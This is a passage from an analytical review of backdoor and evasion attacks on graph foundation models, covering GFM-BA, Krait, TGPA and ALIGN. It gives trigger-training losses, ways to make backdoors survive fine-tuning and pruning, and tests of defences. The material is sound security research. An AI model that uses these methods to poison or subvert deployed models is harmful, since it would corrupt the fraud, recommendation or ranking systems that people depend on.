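The attacked models were GCOPE, which joins graphs from different domains through added nodes, and MDGPT and SAMGPT, which adapt to new graphs through prompts. The researchers pre-trained each model on four graphs, then adapted it to a fifth with five labelled examples per class. In the table, "one class" means that all triggered nodes end up in some fixed class, as with CrossBA, and "chosen class" means that they end up in the class the attacker wants. "Pruned" is the one-class rate after a defence that cuts every link between nodes with a cosine similarity below 0.1, and "fine-tuned" is the one-class rate after the user fine-tunes the encoder. All figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

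| Victim and measure | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Photo | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCOPE, one class | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| GCOPE, chosen class | 90.4 | 89.1 | 100 | 84.5 | 78.5 |
| GCOPE, pruned | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GCOPE, clean accuracy | 61.5 | 60.1 | 54.4 | 65.8 | 54.8 |
| SAMGPT, one class | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SAMGPT, chosen class | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
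| SAMGPT, pruned | 88.3 | 86.0 | 93.6 | 86.0 | 84.6 |
| SAMGPT, fine-tuned | 98.7 | – | – | 96.0 | 98.6 |
| SAMGPT, clean accuracy | 63.5 | 61.7 | 65.9 | 80.6 | 69.2 |
| MDGPT, one class | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| MDGPT, chosen class | 96.6 | 99.4 | 100 | 97.7 | 93.2 |
| MDGPT, pruned | 81.3 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 89.6 | 85.2 |
| MDGPT, fine-tuned | 99.3 | – | – | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| MDGPT, clean accuracy | 60.9 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 79.2 | 71.8 |

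Pruning reduced the attack's success on SAMGPT and MDGPT by roughly 6 to 19 points. On GCOPE, pruning had no effect on the citation graphs, and the attack succeeded more often after pruning on the two product graphs, possibly because pruning also cuts genuine links between dissimilar nodes and leaves the victim with fewer real neighbours to outweigh the trigger. Fitting the trigger to each victim helps it survive pruning. With one fixed trigger for all victims, success on SAMGPT after pruning fell from 86.0% to 69.0% on Photo and from 84.6% to 53.2% on Computers.

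The results after fine-tuning are weaker evidence for anchoring than the paper suggests. CrossBA, which has no such mechanism, lost at most 9.4 points in the same test. On Photo with SAMGPT, the paper reports 98.2% attack success after fine-tuning with anchoring and 94.2% without. But the 98.2% matches the result for a β ten times the usual value, and at that setting success after pruning drops to 76.2%. With the usual β, success after fine-tuning is 96.0%, 1.8 points higher than without anchoring. The standard deviation is 2.55 points and the test set has only 100 products, so this gain could easily be chance. The backdoor probably persists mostly because fine-tuning on a few labels changes an encoder so little. The researchers tested only one learning rate, 0.001, and did not report this test for GCOPE.

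GFM-BA never alters the encoder, so its clean accuracy serves as a baseline for how much CrossBA harms the model. MDGPT's clean accuracy on Cora was 42.4% with CrossBA and 60.9% with GFM-BA, and the gap on the other four graphs ranged from 11 to 23 points. Lyu and colleagues had found losses of at most six points on the prompting methods they tested, so CrossBA is not stealthy on every model.

### What the trial queries cost

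GFM-BA's control over the label comes entirely from trial and error. With a random target vector instead, the attacker got the chosen class on SAMGPT 12.5% of the time on Photo (eight classes) and 10.0% of the time on Computers (ten classes), exactly the rates expected from random guessing.

In each trial, the attacker adds a trigger to the live graph and observes the resulting label. Luo and colleagues write that a few trials are enough, but they don't report a number. If the 500 targets were split evenly among ten classes, the attacker would need ten trials on average, and 29 for a 95% chance of success. If only 2% of the targets led to the desired class, the attacker would need 50 trials on average.

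Whether that is practical depends on the application. The paper's examples are a citation ranking, where an attacker publishes dummy papers and watches a public leaderboard, and a shopping site, where fake accounts reveal how the recommendations change. In both, the attacker gets quick feedback and rarely faces a penalty for a failed attempt. A bank might close an account after the first suspicious payment without saying why, so an attacker would need a new account for each attempt. Limits on how quickly new accounts can form links would also make the attack harder.

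The trials also make the comparison with earlier attacks uneven, because the earlier attacks are given none. Their chosen-class success rates are their one-class rates divided by the number of classes. On Cora with GCOPE, for example, CrossBA's success rate is 100% for one class and 14.29%, or one seventh, for a chosen class. GFM-BA's large lead on this measure therefore comes from an ability the other methods lack rather than from performing the same attack better.

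### A learned trigger for a clean encoder

Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who injects a backdoor into an encoder and releases the compromised version, but their algorithm takes a clean encoder, keeps it frozen, and outputs only a trigger generator. The user therefore downloads the same weights that an honest publisher would release. According to the paper, the attack activates a "latent backdoor" already in the encoder.

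By the definitions used here, GFM-BA is closer to an evasion attack with a reusable, learned trigger than to a backdoor, because nobody planted anything in the encoder, and most encoders may have inputs that push their outputs towards a chosen point. There is still a case for calling it a backdoor, since the same generator works on many victims, the encoder behaves normally on clean inputs, and GCBA's natural version set a precedent for the name. CrossBA is a backdoor in the full sense because the attacker trains the harmful behaviour into the weights.

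A checksum exposes a CrossBA encoder only if the attacker tampered with someone else's release and the user can compare it with the original. If the attacker published the original, the checksum will match. The user could still look for unusual behaviour in the weights or retrain the encoder from trusted data. Inspecting the weights can't reveal a GFM-BA attack, because the attack doesn't change them.

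An honest publisher does not protect users against GFM-BA either. The attacker needs the encoder's weights and some suitable graphs to train the generator, so anyone who can download a public encoder could attempt the attack. Training the generator took 15 to 30 minutes on a single graphics card. Keeping the weights private would make the attack harder, but it would not protect against a CrossBA backdoor planted by the publisher. Retraining the encoder might also disable natural triggers, which Zhang and colleagues found carried over to other encoders less reliably than planted ones.

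Because GFM-BA attacks a clean model, the most informative baseline would be an ordinary evasion attack that adds three nodes to the same graph and uses the same number of trial queries. The paper compares GFM-BA only with backdoors, so it doesn't show whether preparing triggers during pre-training gives an attacker an advantage over inference-time attacks on the same public encoder. The paper also doesn't test a defence that trains the user's part of the model on attacked inputs, as AGP does with its prompts. Such a defence could work whether or not anyone had tampered with the weights.

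## Backdoors planted through graph prompts

Downloading an encoder from a trustworthy publisher and keeping it frozen protects a user from poisoned encoders such as CrossBA's, but not from every backdoor. The finished model also contains a prompt and a classifier, and an attacker who can influence their training can plant a backdoor there. A backdoor is easy to hide in the prompt because the prompt already changes the encoder's input in roughly the way a trigger does.

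### Why a prompt resembles a trigger

All-in-One, called ProG in the CrossBA experiments, links a small trainable graph to the neighbourhood of each node that needs a label. An attacker can build a trigger in much the same way but train it to produce the wrong label.

Suppose a frozen encoder averages an account's score with its neighbours' scores, and a bank treats any result above 5 as fraud. A fraudulent account and its only neighbour both score 8. Adding a prompt node that scores 4 lowers the average to about 6.7, so the bank still catches the account. If the fraudster then attaches a trigger node that scores −5, the average falls to 3.75 and the account passes, even though the encoder's weights haven't changed.

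*Krait* (Song, Singh and Palanisamy, 2024) compared the effects of ordinary and poisoned prompt tuning. Ordinary prompt tuning made nodes less similar to their neighbours within each small subgraph, but made the vectors of neighbouring subgraphs more similar. Tuning on a poisoned graph changed both measures in the same way, so a detector that looks for unusually dissimilar neighbours would find little. The pattern reversed in one transfer, from a shopping graph to Cora, where the prompt-tuned model was only 30% accurate anyway.

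### Krait poisons the tuning data

Krait's attacker cannot see the pre-training data or change the encoder. During tuning, however, the attacker can see the user's graph, relabel some training nodes, read intermediate outputs such as node vectors, and supply a custom loss function. The attacker can also attach triggers at prediction time. The paper suggests that the attacker could be a malicious user of a platform that offers custom training, or a contractor who tunes models for others.

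The attacker first looks for nodes that are easy to misclassify, using a score that needs no trained model:

$$h_v = \big(1 - q_v(y_v)\big)\sum_{y}\Big|q_v(y) - \frac{1}{C}\Big|$$

Here $q_v(y)$ is the share of node v's neighbours with label y, $y_v$ is v's own label, and C is the number of classes. On Cora, which has seven classes, a node whose neighbours all share one other label scores 12/7, or about 1.71. The score is 0.86 if the neighbours are split evenly among four other labels, and 0 if they all share v's label. Krait poisons high-scoring nodes with few links.

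It can build the trigger in three ways. In "Invoke", the attacker runs an open-source prompt tuner on a private copy of the data, with most of the victim class relabelled, and uses the resulting prompt as a fixed trigger. In "Interact" and "Modify", the trigger is trained alongside the user's prompt. Interact attaches the trigger before the ordinary prompt, and Modify attaches it afterwards. All three add a penalty to the training loss:

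$$\frac{\alpha}{|V_p|}\sum_{j \in V_p}\max\Big(0,\ \beta - \big[\text{sim}(z_j, c_{\text{target}}) - \text{sim}(z_j, c_{\text{victim}})\big]\Big)$$

where $V_p$ is the set of poisoned nodes, $z_j$ is a poisoned node's vector, and the two c's are the average vectors of the target and victim classes. The penalty stops only when the node is closer to the target class than to its own by a margin β.

The table gives attack success rates and clean accuracy in per cent, averaged over five trials. The single victim class is always the smallest class, and the target class is always the largest.

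| Pre-training graph, then user's graph | One class, Invoke | One class, Interact | One class, Modify | All other classes, any method | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer, Cora | 100 | 62.2 | 59.6 | 100 | 85.8–86.8 |
| Physics, CiteSeer | 100 | 31.8 | 43.3 | 99.9–100 | 79.9–82.0 |
| Physics, Computers | 99.5 | 31.1 | 38.1 | 99.6–100 | 61.7–63.8 |

A harder version, in which each class has a different target, succeeded only 7% to 32% of the time.

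Krait poisoned 2% of the victim class's training nodes, which is 0.15% to 2% of all training nodes. On Cora, that meant two nodes for the attack on one class and 22 for the attack on all the others. The figure of two understates the data the attack uses, because Invoke's attacker has already trained the trigger in private on many relabelled nodes. Without that private training, the attack on one class worked between 31% and 62% of the time.

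Choosing nodes by the score contributed little. Without the extra penalty, random selection beat it in 17 of 27 comparisons. In the Invoke attack on one class of the Computers dataset, the success rate was 53.5% with random nodes, 43.2% with high-scoring nodes and 99.5% once the penalty was included.

Clean accuracy barely changed, but on the Computers dataset this is weak evidence that the attack is stealthy. The unattacked model had 61.9% accuracy and an F1 score of only 28.3, so it must already have done badly on many of the ten classes.

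Song and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who cannot change the victim's loss function or see intermediate outputs. They poisoned nine nodes of one Cora class, using triggers trained on a stand-in model. The attack succeeded every time when the stand-in was a graph transformer, the same architecture as the victim, but only 41% of the time when it was a GCN and 27% when it was a graph attention network.

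### TGPA supplies the prompt and the classifier

*Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack called TGPA. The attacker is a service provider who gives the user a finished prompt and classifier. The encoder is clean, and the attacker can run it but not change it. The attacker knows the task, the prompting method and the dataset, and can poison as many nodes as they like because the user never sees the graph used for tuning.

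Earlier graph backdoors do poorly here because they rely on training the encoder to link the trigger to the target class. When the encoder is frozen, only the classifier can learn this link, and the classifier may be very simple. In GraphPrompt, it stores the average vector of each class and picks the class whose average is most similar to the input's vector.

Suppose 100 honest accounts are at 0 on a line, fraudulent ones are at 10, and a trigger moves a fraudulent account only to 9. If the attacker adds 20 triggered accounts to the honest class, that class's average rises to 180/120, or 1.5. The boundary, halfway between the two class averages, moves from 5 to 5.75, so a triggered account at 9 is still classified as fraudulent.

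TGPA therefore trains the prompt as well. It starts with an ordinary prompt and classifier, so that clean accuracy is good from the outset. A small network g then generates a trigger for each node from the node's prompted vector, and training alternates between two levels:

$$\min_{g}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}}(g, p^*, c^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p^*, c^* = \arg\min_{p,\,c}\ \big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(p, c) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(g, p, c)\big]$$

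The inner level trains the prompt p and classifier c to label clean nodes correctly and triggered nodes as the target class. The outer level trains g to produce triggers that exploit the current prompt and classifier. With GraphPrompt, for example, a trigger might raise one number in the encoder's output that is near zero for clean nodes. The prompt can learn to give that number a large weight, which would have little effect on clean nodes but dominate the result for triggered ones.

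The next table shows the results with a GCN encoder, as percentages averaged over five runs. GPPT is a prompting method that labels a node by predicting which class's token it links to. The older attacks are SBA, which attaches a random subgraph, and GTA and UGBA, which generate a trigger for each node.

| Graph and prompt method | Accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, TGPA | Success, best older attack | Success, trained prompt with fixed trigger | Success, TGPA |
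|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GraphPrompt | 73.7 | 73.2 | 28.9 | 32.0 | 91.3 |
| Cora, All-in-One | 66.2 | 63.7 | 24.0 | 25.1 | 71.7 |
| Cora, GPPT | 74.4 | 74.4 | 47.4 | 53.2 | 81.9 |
| CiteSeer, GraphPrompt | 64.4 | 62.7 | 39.4 | 10.7 | 94.2 |
| CiteSeer, All-in-One | 62.0 | 61.0 | 28.0 | 49.0 | 75.0 |
| CiteSeer, GPPT | 62.0 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 59.7 | 73.6 |
| PubMed, GraphPrompt | 71.0 | 70.4 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 88.3 |
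| PubMed, All-in-One | 67.6 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 50.0 | 100 |
| PubMed, GPPT | 78.1 | 78.1 | 50.2 | 51.4 | 70.8 |

The comparison is partly unfair to the older attacks, which could retrain only the classifier. But the version with a fixed trigger did train the prompt, and it was often little better. GTA and UGBA learn their triggers, but against a clean prompt, and they also fell well short. The successful attack combines a learned trigger with a trained prompt. The paper's description of older attacks as ineffective fits GraphPrompt better than GPPT, where one of them reached 63.6% on CiteSeer.

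TGPA also worked when the encoder was pre-trained on a different graph. With PubMed as the pre-training graph, it succeeded on 82% to 97% of nodes in Cora and CiteSeer.

### Surviving a retrained classifier

A cautious user might retrain the supplied parts on clean data. To prepare for this, TGPA replaces the inner loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(p) + \lambda\,\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(p + \delta)$$

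At each step, the attack finds the small change δ to the prompt that would most damage the backdoor, then trains the prompt so that the backdoor still works under that change. This worst-case training protects the backdoor from the user. AGP, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the same kind of training to defend users.

The following success rates are all for GraphPrompt, in per cent.

| Graph | Prompt and classifier as supplied | Classifier fine-tuned by user | Fine-tuned, without the worst-case loss | Classifier trained by user |
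|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.3 | 76.3 | 41.0 | 81.0 |
| CiteSeer | 94.2 | 78.1 | 45.2 | 87.5 |
| PubMed | 88.3 | 74.6 | 37.6 | 81.0 |

Lin and colleagues write that fine-tuning the classifier lowers the attack's success rate by less than 5%, but the drop in their own figures is 14 to 16 points. After fine-tuning, about three quarters of triggered nodes still got the attacker's label.

The worst-case loss accounts for changes to the prompt, but it helps the attack mainly when the classifier changes too. On Cora, it raised the attack's success rate from 85.4% to 89.7% when the user fine-tuned only the prompt, and from 39.1% to 80.1% when the user fine-tuned both the prompt and the classifier. Perhaps the loss moves triggered nodes so far into the target class that a moderate shift in the decision boundary doesn't change how they are classified.

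GraphPrompt's classifier has no trainable weights, and fine-tuning it only adds clean nodes to the class averages. So the tests don't show how well the backdoor would work against a classifier that a user could retrain more thoroughly.

### Who would use a stranger's prompt?

Krait's attacker needs access to the user's tuning data and some control over the tuning, while TGPA's attacker needs the user to accept a finished prompt. Both must know much more about the task than CrossBA's attacker, who controls the encoder instead. All three must be able to attach a trigger at prediction time.

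Lin and colleagues argue that people often share prompts, and that a user cannot judge a graph prompt by reading it. The second point is sound, but it is doubtful that many users want prompts from strangers. Pre-training an encoder takes a lot of computation, whereas the Krait experiments tuned a prompt in ten epochs. A user with enough clean labels to retrain TGPA's classifier could probably train a prompt too. The more likely victims are organisations that lack labelled data or expertise and so pay a contractor or rely on a platform to tune the prompt. Neither paper tested its attack on a commercial service.

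Some attacks work even if the victim never uses a graph prompt from a stranger. CP-GBA, from *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, uses prompt tuning only to make triggers that transfer between training methods. The attacker then plants these triggers in data that others collect, for instance by creating fake social media accounts, and gives the poisoned nodes the target label. On prompt-tuned Cora models the attack succeeded 99% of the time, but those models were only 34% accurate on clean nodes, and few people would deploy a model that inaccurate.

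Two attacks target models that also read text. In *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026), Lin, Gao and colleagues hide a malicious prompt inside a downloadable text encoder. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) attacks the prompt tuning.

### Defences against malicious prompts

The Krait paper tested three defences on the transfer from CiteSeer to Cora. One reduces each subgraph's links to their main patterns, and the other two add random noise to the features or to the subgraph vectors. None lowered the success rate of attacks that had succeeded every time, and the success rates of the weaker attacks on one class changed by less than five points, mostly upwards. The paper only argues that GNNGuard (which cuts links between dissimilar nodes), randomized smoothing and model inspection would fail or require too many resources, so Krait's resistance to them is unproven. It also suggests watching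 for predictions with unusually high confidence, but most clean nodes had confidence close to 1 as well.

Cutting links between dissimilar nodes, a defence tested against TGPA, raised the attack's success rate from 91.3% to 93.6% on Cora and from 88.3% to 91.4% on PubMed, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 and 8 points. RIGBD, another defence, which removes random edges to expose triggers, did slightly better against CP-GBA, lowering its success rate on prompt-tuned Cora models from 99% to 91%.

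The graph prompt defences published in 2026 mostly address a different attacker, who alters the links in an honest user's graph. *GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes two such defences. The first gives separate prompts to nodes that look vulnerable, such as those with few links or dissimilar neighbours. The second trains a network on features alone and uses its most confident predictions as extra labels for tuning. After Metattack changed 25% of Cora's edges, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.3% with the second defence and from 67.8% to 43.2% with the best rival prompt. The paper's "adaptive" attacks were built to defeat older defences, not GPromptShield.

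A trigger attached to a node doesn't affect a network that uses only the node's own features, so that network's predictions might expose nodes that Krait has relabelled. The paper does not test this.

Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, train a detector of false edges on one large graph, then use prompts to adapt it to other graphs. It beat eight earlier defences in 78% of the settings tested. A backdoor trigger also needs an edge to reach its victim, but the detector might miss that edge if it links to a new node designed to fit in. The detector learns from edges inserted between existing nodes by an attack on accuracy.

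The closest match to TGPA's threat comes from medical imaging, where *BAPLe++* (2026) assumes that the model is clean, the supplied prompt may be poisoned and the user has a few clean labelled examples. The user trains a new prompt on those examples, with a second loss term that pushes its class vectors away from the suspect prompt's so that it does not relearn a layout that suits the trigger. On graphs, GraphPrompt's class averages could serve as the class vectors. A graph user with clean labels could also simply discard the supplied prompt and train a new one, which the TGPA experiments did not test.

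## Attacking the shared representation of six graph foundation models

Graph foundation models may be vulnerable to a kind of evasion attack that does not work on ordinary graph networks. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (Kumar and Mishra, 2026) argues that the target is the step that converts every graph into a common format, because a flaw there might affect every domain at once. The paper's attack, ALIGN, badly degraded the performance of several of the six public models tested. But several of the models were no easier to break at this step than an ordinary network, and changes designed for one kind of graph had little effect on a very different kind.

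### How the six models convert graphs

Kumar and Mishra write the conversion step as a map Φ and the rest of the model as a decoder g, so the prediction for an input x is g(Φ(x)). The decoder receives only the map's output. The six models build this map in four ways.

OpenGraph works from the links. A graph of 2,708 papers has an adjacency matrix with 2,708 columns and a graph of 10,000 shoppers has one with 10,000, so a network with a fixed input size can't read both. Xia, Kao and Huang (2024), in *OpenGraph*, compress each row to a fixed length with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main patterns in a matrix and ranks them by strength. The row for node v becomes

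$$e_v = \tilde{A}_{v,:}\cdot \text{LN}\big(U\sqrt{\Lambda}\ \|\ V\sqrt{\Lambda}\big), \qquad \tilde{A} = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \dots + \bar{A}^L$$

$\bar{A}$ is the adjacency matrix scaled by the number of links each node has, and its powers link nodes several steps apart. U and V hold the patterns, Λ holds their strengths, and LN puts the values on a common scale. The resulting vectors, called spectral tokens, are the input to a transformer.

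*AnyGraph* (Xia and Huang, 2024) runs one SVD on the links and another on the features. It reverses the order of the feature numbers before adding the two results, so the strongest link patterns are added to the weakest feature patterns. It then passes the graph to whichever of several small networks best distinguishes the graph's real edges from random pairs of nodes.

GraphAny, from *Fully-inductive Node Classification on Arbitrary Graphs* (2024), fits several simple linear models to each new graph, using a formula to compute their weights directly, without iterative training. A small trained component then combines the models' predictions based on the distances between those predictions.

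OFA and ZeroG use a language model to turn each node's text and each class description into vectors in the same space. ZeroG chooses the class whose vector is most similar to the node's, while OFA feeds both vectors to trained yes-or-no classifiers (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *ZeroGAR*).

GFT replaces each node's vector with the nearest entries in a codebook, its learned vocabulary of computation trees. This is like rounding to either 0 or 10, where 4.9 becomes 0 and 5.1 becomes 10. A tiny change to the vector usually has no effect but occasionally causes a large jump.

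### Editing an input or changing its vector

ALIGN acts only at prediction time and needs no access to training. Unlike GFM-BA, the attack by Luo and colleagues, it doesn't need a trigger generator prepared in advance. Kumar and Mishra use it in two settings, with very different results.

In an input attack, the attacker edits the model's input, such as links, features or text, and the model converts it to a vector as usual. In a direct attack, the researchers change the vector itself after the map has produced it. Nobody outside the system could do this, so a direct attack only shows how much damage would be possible if some input led to the changed vector.

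On Cora, changing OpenGraph's tokens directly by 40% to 80% of their length lowered its accuracy from 75% to 1%. But altering a fifth of the edges moved the tokens by less than 5% of their length.

In most cases, ALIGN follows the gradient of the model's error within a budget, much like the attack used to train AGP's prompts. ALIGN measures the error against the true labels of the test nodes, so the attacker is assumed to know them. An attacker without these labels could try using the model's predictions on the clean graph instead.

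Kumar and Mishra describe how hard a node is to flip with a simple formula:

$$b = \frac{m}{\kappa}$$

The margin m is the distance from the node's vector to the point where the prediction changes. The gain κ is how far one unit of permitted editing moves the vector towards that point. For example, the prediction for a hypothetical node with a margin of 0.6 changes at a budget of 0.2 if the gain is 3, and at 1.2 if the gain is 0.5. The formula m/κ treats the boundary as flat and the gain as constant, so it holds only for small changes.

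In the spectral models, the gain depends on how close the patterns are in strength, because patterns of nearly equal strength mix easily. For example, suppose a two-by-two matrix has 1 and 0.9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing both zeros to 0.05 turns its main pattern by 22.5 degrees. If the diagonal is 1 and 0.1, the same edit turns it by only about 3 degrees.

The formula was less useful for predicting which models are vulnerable. Across 21 combinations of model and graph, clean accuracy, a rough stand-in for the margins, had almost no correlation (0.01) with the success of input attacks. The gain had a correlation of 0.72, but Kumar and Mishra estimated it from the early part of the same attack curves whose peaks it was meant to predict. They also computed a version from the decoder's sensitivity, without running any attack. Its rank correlation with the size of the direct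 change needed was 0.65 over eleven cases, nine of which were ordinary networks, but the correlation was no longer significant when OpenGraph was excluded.

### What input attacks achieved

The table gives relative accuracy loss in per cent. "Largest" is the worst result across all graphs, attacks and budgets tried. AnyGraph predicts links, so its figures are losses of recall, where recall is the share of a node's true links that appear among the model's top 20 suggestions.

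| Model | What the attacker edits | Graphs | Largest loss | Average loss | Largest loss, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | Node features | 9 | 98 | 76 | 99 |
| ZeroG | Class descriptions | 5 | 69 | 32 | 100 |
| OFA | Class descriptions | 2 | 63 | 59 | 100 |
| AnyGraph | Edges | 6 | 47 | 31 | 82 |
| OpenGraph | Edges | 3 | 30 | 17 | 99 |
| GFT | No input attack available | – | – | – | 71 |

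GraphAny did worst, probably because its final answer depends so directly on its linear models. The attack cut its accuracy by at least 61% on eight of the nine graphs. On Cora, changing about four feature entries per node cut its accuracy by 52%, while random changes of the same size cut it by at most 5%. However, if the attack edits all 2,708 papers in the graph, it makes more than 10,000 changes, most of them to papers the attacker didn't write.

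Beyond the stated budgets, Kumar and Mishra do not require edits to go unnoticed, and they present the feature and edge results as upper limits on an attacker's power. The text attack also requires the new class description to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 to the old one, and the attacker may replace up to eight word pieces per class. The attack is efficient because one edited description affects every node's score for that class.

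But class descriptions usually come from whoever deploys the model. Someone who writes product reviews or fills in a social media profile controls the text of a few nodes but not the list of classes, so the figures for ZeroG and OFA apply to an attacker with unusual access. The attack also had no effect on ZeroG on Reddit and Instagram, two social graphs with only two classes each.

Kumar and Mishra also tested these two models in incomplete form. They replaced OFA's trained decoder with a simpler text comparison, and they ran ZeroG without its LoRA fine-tuning or a processing step called belief propagation. The attacks therefore show a weakness in the text embeddings more clearly than in either complete model.

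The figure for OpenGraph is too low. Kumar and Mishra also tried two older edge attacks, Metattack and PGD, which were designed against a separate two-layer GCN and applied to OpenGraph unchanged. With a fifth of the edges altered, the relative losses in per cent were as follows.

| Graph | ALIGN | Metattack | PGD | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4 | 23 | 25 | 9 |
| Citeseer | 17 | 26 | 23 | 10 |
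| PubMed | 30 | – | 63 | 6 |

On Cora, ALIGN did worse than random changes. Kumar and Mishra claim no advantage over older attacks here. They count a model as broken when an input attack removes more than half of its accuracy, and three of the six models meet that standard by their count. Including PGD's 63% reduction in accuracy on PubMed would add a fourth.

The gradient is a poor guide for edge attacks on OpenGraph because it leaves out how each edge change would affect the SVD patterns. Kumar and Mishra therefore built a separate attack on a formula for how the patterns rotate when an edge changes. Changing a tenth of the edges this way caused a 15% loss, compared with 3% for random changes. But the formula divides by the gaps between pattern strengths, and the median gap in OpenGraph's real input is only about 0.0004. With gaps this small, the patterns are barely defined, and the SVD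 program returns different ones from run to run. Kumar and Mishra attribute OpenGraph's remaining resistance to this instability rather than to real robustness. PGD, a simpler attack that ignores the patterns, did better, which supports their explanation.

Keeping a model's weights private may not be much protection. When Kumar and Mishra attacked ZeroG using only its output scores, they did 73% to 83% of the damage possible with full access, using a few hundred queries per node. Their test changed embeddings rather than text, so a real attacker might need more queries. An attacker could also copy the model first and work out the edits on the copy. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) reports copying a text-based model with 0.07% of its original training time and an average accuracy difference of 0.0015.

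### A different test of OFA and ZeroG

Zhang and colleagues tested OFA and ZeroG more realistically, as part of a benchmark of 13 models that classify nodes in graphs they haven't seen. Their attacker doesn't know the victim model and designs each attack against a GCN. The attacker may change edges, add new nodes with their own text, or have a language model rewrite the text of 10% to 40% of the test nodes.

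ZeroG lost an average of 40% of its accuracy to edge changes and 42% to added nodes, but only 8% to rewritten text. On History, a graph of 41,551 books, adding 450 nodes lowered its accuracy from 37.6% to 12.8%. In this set-up ZeroG spread features through the graph for ten rounds, so false neighbours had many chances to influence a node. Kumar and Mishra's main result for ZeroG comes from its class descriptions, and anyone who reads only that could miss the more practical danger from fake accounts or products.

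The 8% figure for text partly reflects the smaller attack. The attacker rewrote about 23% of the texts on average, so if rewriting a node's text mostly affects that node, the average loss could hardly have been much more than a quarter.

OFA lost only 2% to edge changes, 13% to added nodes and 8% to text. These small losses aren't good evidence of robustness, because OFA had little accuracy to lose. Its clean accuracy was 10.0% on WikiCS, which has ten classes, and 0.3% on a graph of children's books with 24 classes. Guo and colleagues used labels to adapt OFA to each graph in their benchmark, and it lost accuracy both when they added random noise to the features and when they deleted random edges.

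### Are foundation models more fragile than ordinary networks?

A large enough change to the internal vectors would break any classifier, so Kumar and Mishra ran a control for the direct attacks in the first table. They trained a GCN, a GraphSAGE network and a graph attention network separately on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, and attacked the vectors just before the final layer. They recorded the size of the change needed to halve accuracy, as a fraction of the vectors' average length.

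| Model | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Nine ordinary networks | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| GraphAny | 0.62 |
| AnyGraph | 0.56 |
| GFT | 0.55 |
| OFA and ZeroG | 0.14 |
| OpenGraph | 0.12 |

If a vector has length 10, an ordinary network typically fails after a well-aimed change of length 6, and OpenGraph after one of length 1.2. GraphAny, AnyGraph and GFT are no more fragile than ordinary networks by this measure.

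Kumar and Mishra conclude that OpenGraph is the only exception, but they use a different comparison for the text models. OFA and ZeroG also fail far below the ordinary range. Kumar and Mishra discount this because a plain classifier trained on the same sentence embeddings fails just as early, so the cause is the embeddings rather than how the models use them.

The same is true of OpenGraph, however. On Cora, a linear classifier trained on OpenGraph's tokens failed at 0.04 and a small neural network at 0.09, while OpenGraph's own transformer did not fail until 0.15. The tokens are long vectors that lie close to the boundaries between classes, so a change that is small relative to their length can move them across a boundary. Three of the six models are unusually fragile compared with ordinary networks, and in all three the fragility seems to come from the vectors, not the decoder.

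Kumar and Mishra also traced where the damage occurs in GFT. When they attacked the model while holding its codebook entries at their clean values, its accuracy recovered, so the harm in that attack passed through the codebook. Similar tests on the models with continuous vectors were inconclusive, because every method of removing the suspected part of the vectors either reduced clean accuracy or failed to stop the attack.

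### Carrying one change from graph to graph

If every domain goes through the same map, a single change might cause errors in all of them. Kumar and Mishra tested this by finding one vector that caused as many errors as possible when added to the embedding of every node in Cora. They then added the same vector to the embeddings of other graphs.

A vector optimised with no restriction on its direction removed 76% of the accuracy on Cora but only 6% on PubMed, about the same as a random vector did there. Restricting the search to the sixteen directions along which the shared embeddings vary most reduced the accuracy loss to 51% on Cora but raised it to 22% on PubMed.

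A made-up example with two directions shows why. Suppose the first direction matters on both graphs and the second only on Cora. The free search might find (3, 4), which has length 5, but only the 3 has any effect on PubMed. The restricted search puts the whole length into the first direction, giving (5, 0), which has less effect on Cora and more on PubMed.

The result was stable over three runs, but it shows only a narrow kind of transfer. The attack changes embeddings directly, so the result doesn't show that an edit to real text would have the same effect. Kumar and Mishra call PubMed a distant domain, but Cora and PubMed are both citation networks, of computer science and medical papers respectively. When they tried a bigger jump, from Cora to Reddit, ZeroG lost 5%, no more than with a random change. The evidence doesn't support the paper's broader claim that a single change to the shared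 space degrades every domain.

Centring the embeddings is a simple precaution that can also block this kind of attack. ZeroG subtracts each graph's average embedding from its node embeddings before comparing them with the classes, but OFA does not. If an attacker adds the same vector to every node, the average shifts by that vector too, so the subtraction removes it.

Attacks designed for one model can also harm another. When the attacker changed a fifth of the edges in Citeseer to harm OpenGraph, AnyGraph lost 9.5% of its recall, compared with 0.1% for random changes. When the changes were chosen to harm AnyGraph, OpenGraph also lost 9.5%, but random changes alone led to a 7.5% loss.

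Other attacks are meant to transfer between models without relying on a shared representation. *HeTa* trains an attack model for graphs with several types of node and link, and reports that networks with very different designs share weaknesses in how they use each type of link. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) presents BadGraph, an attack meant to work on both graph networks and language models that classify nodes.

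### Defences that failed

Kumar and Mishra tried four ways to make the models more robust and concluded that none survives an adaptive attacker. That conclusion is accurate for two of them, but the other two had already failed against an ordinary attack.

Standardisation, which rescales the internal numbers, looked best at first. It reduced GraphAny's loss from 38% to 11% when the attacker didn't know about it, but the loss rose to 39% when the attacker included the rescaling in the gradient calculation.

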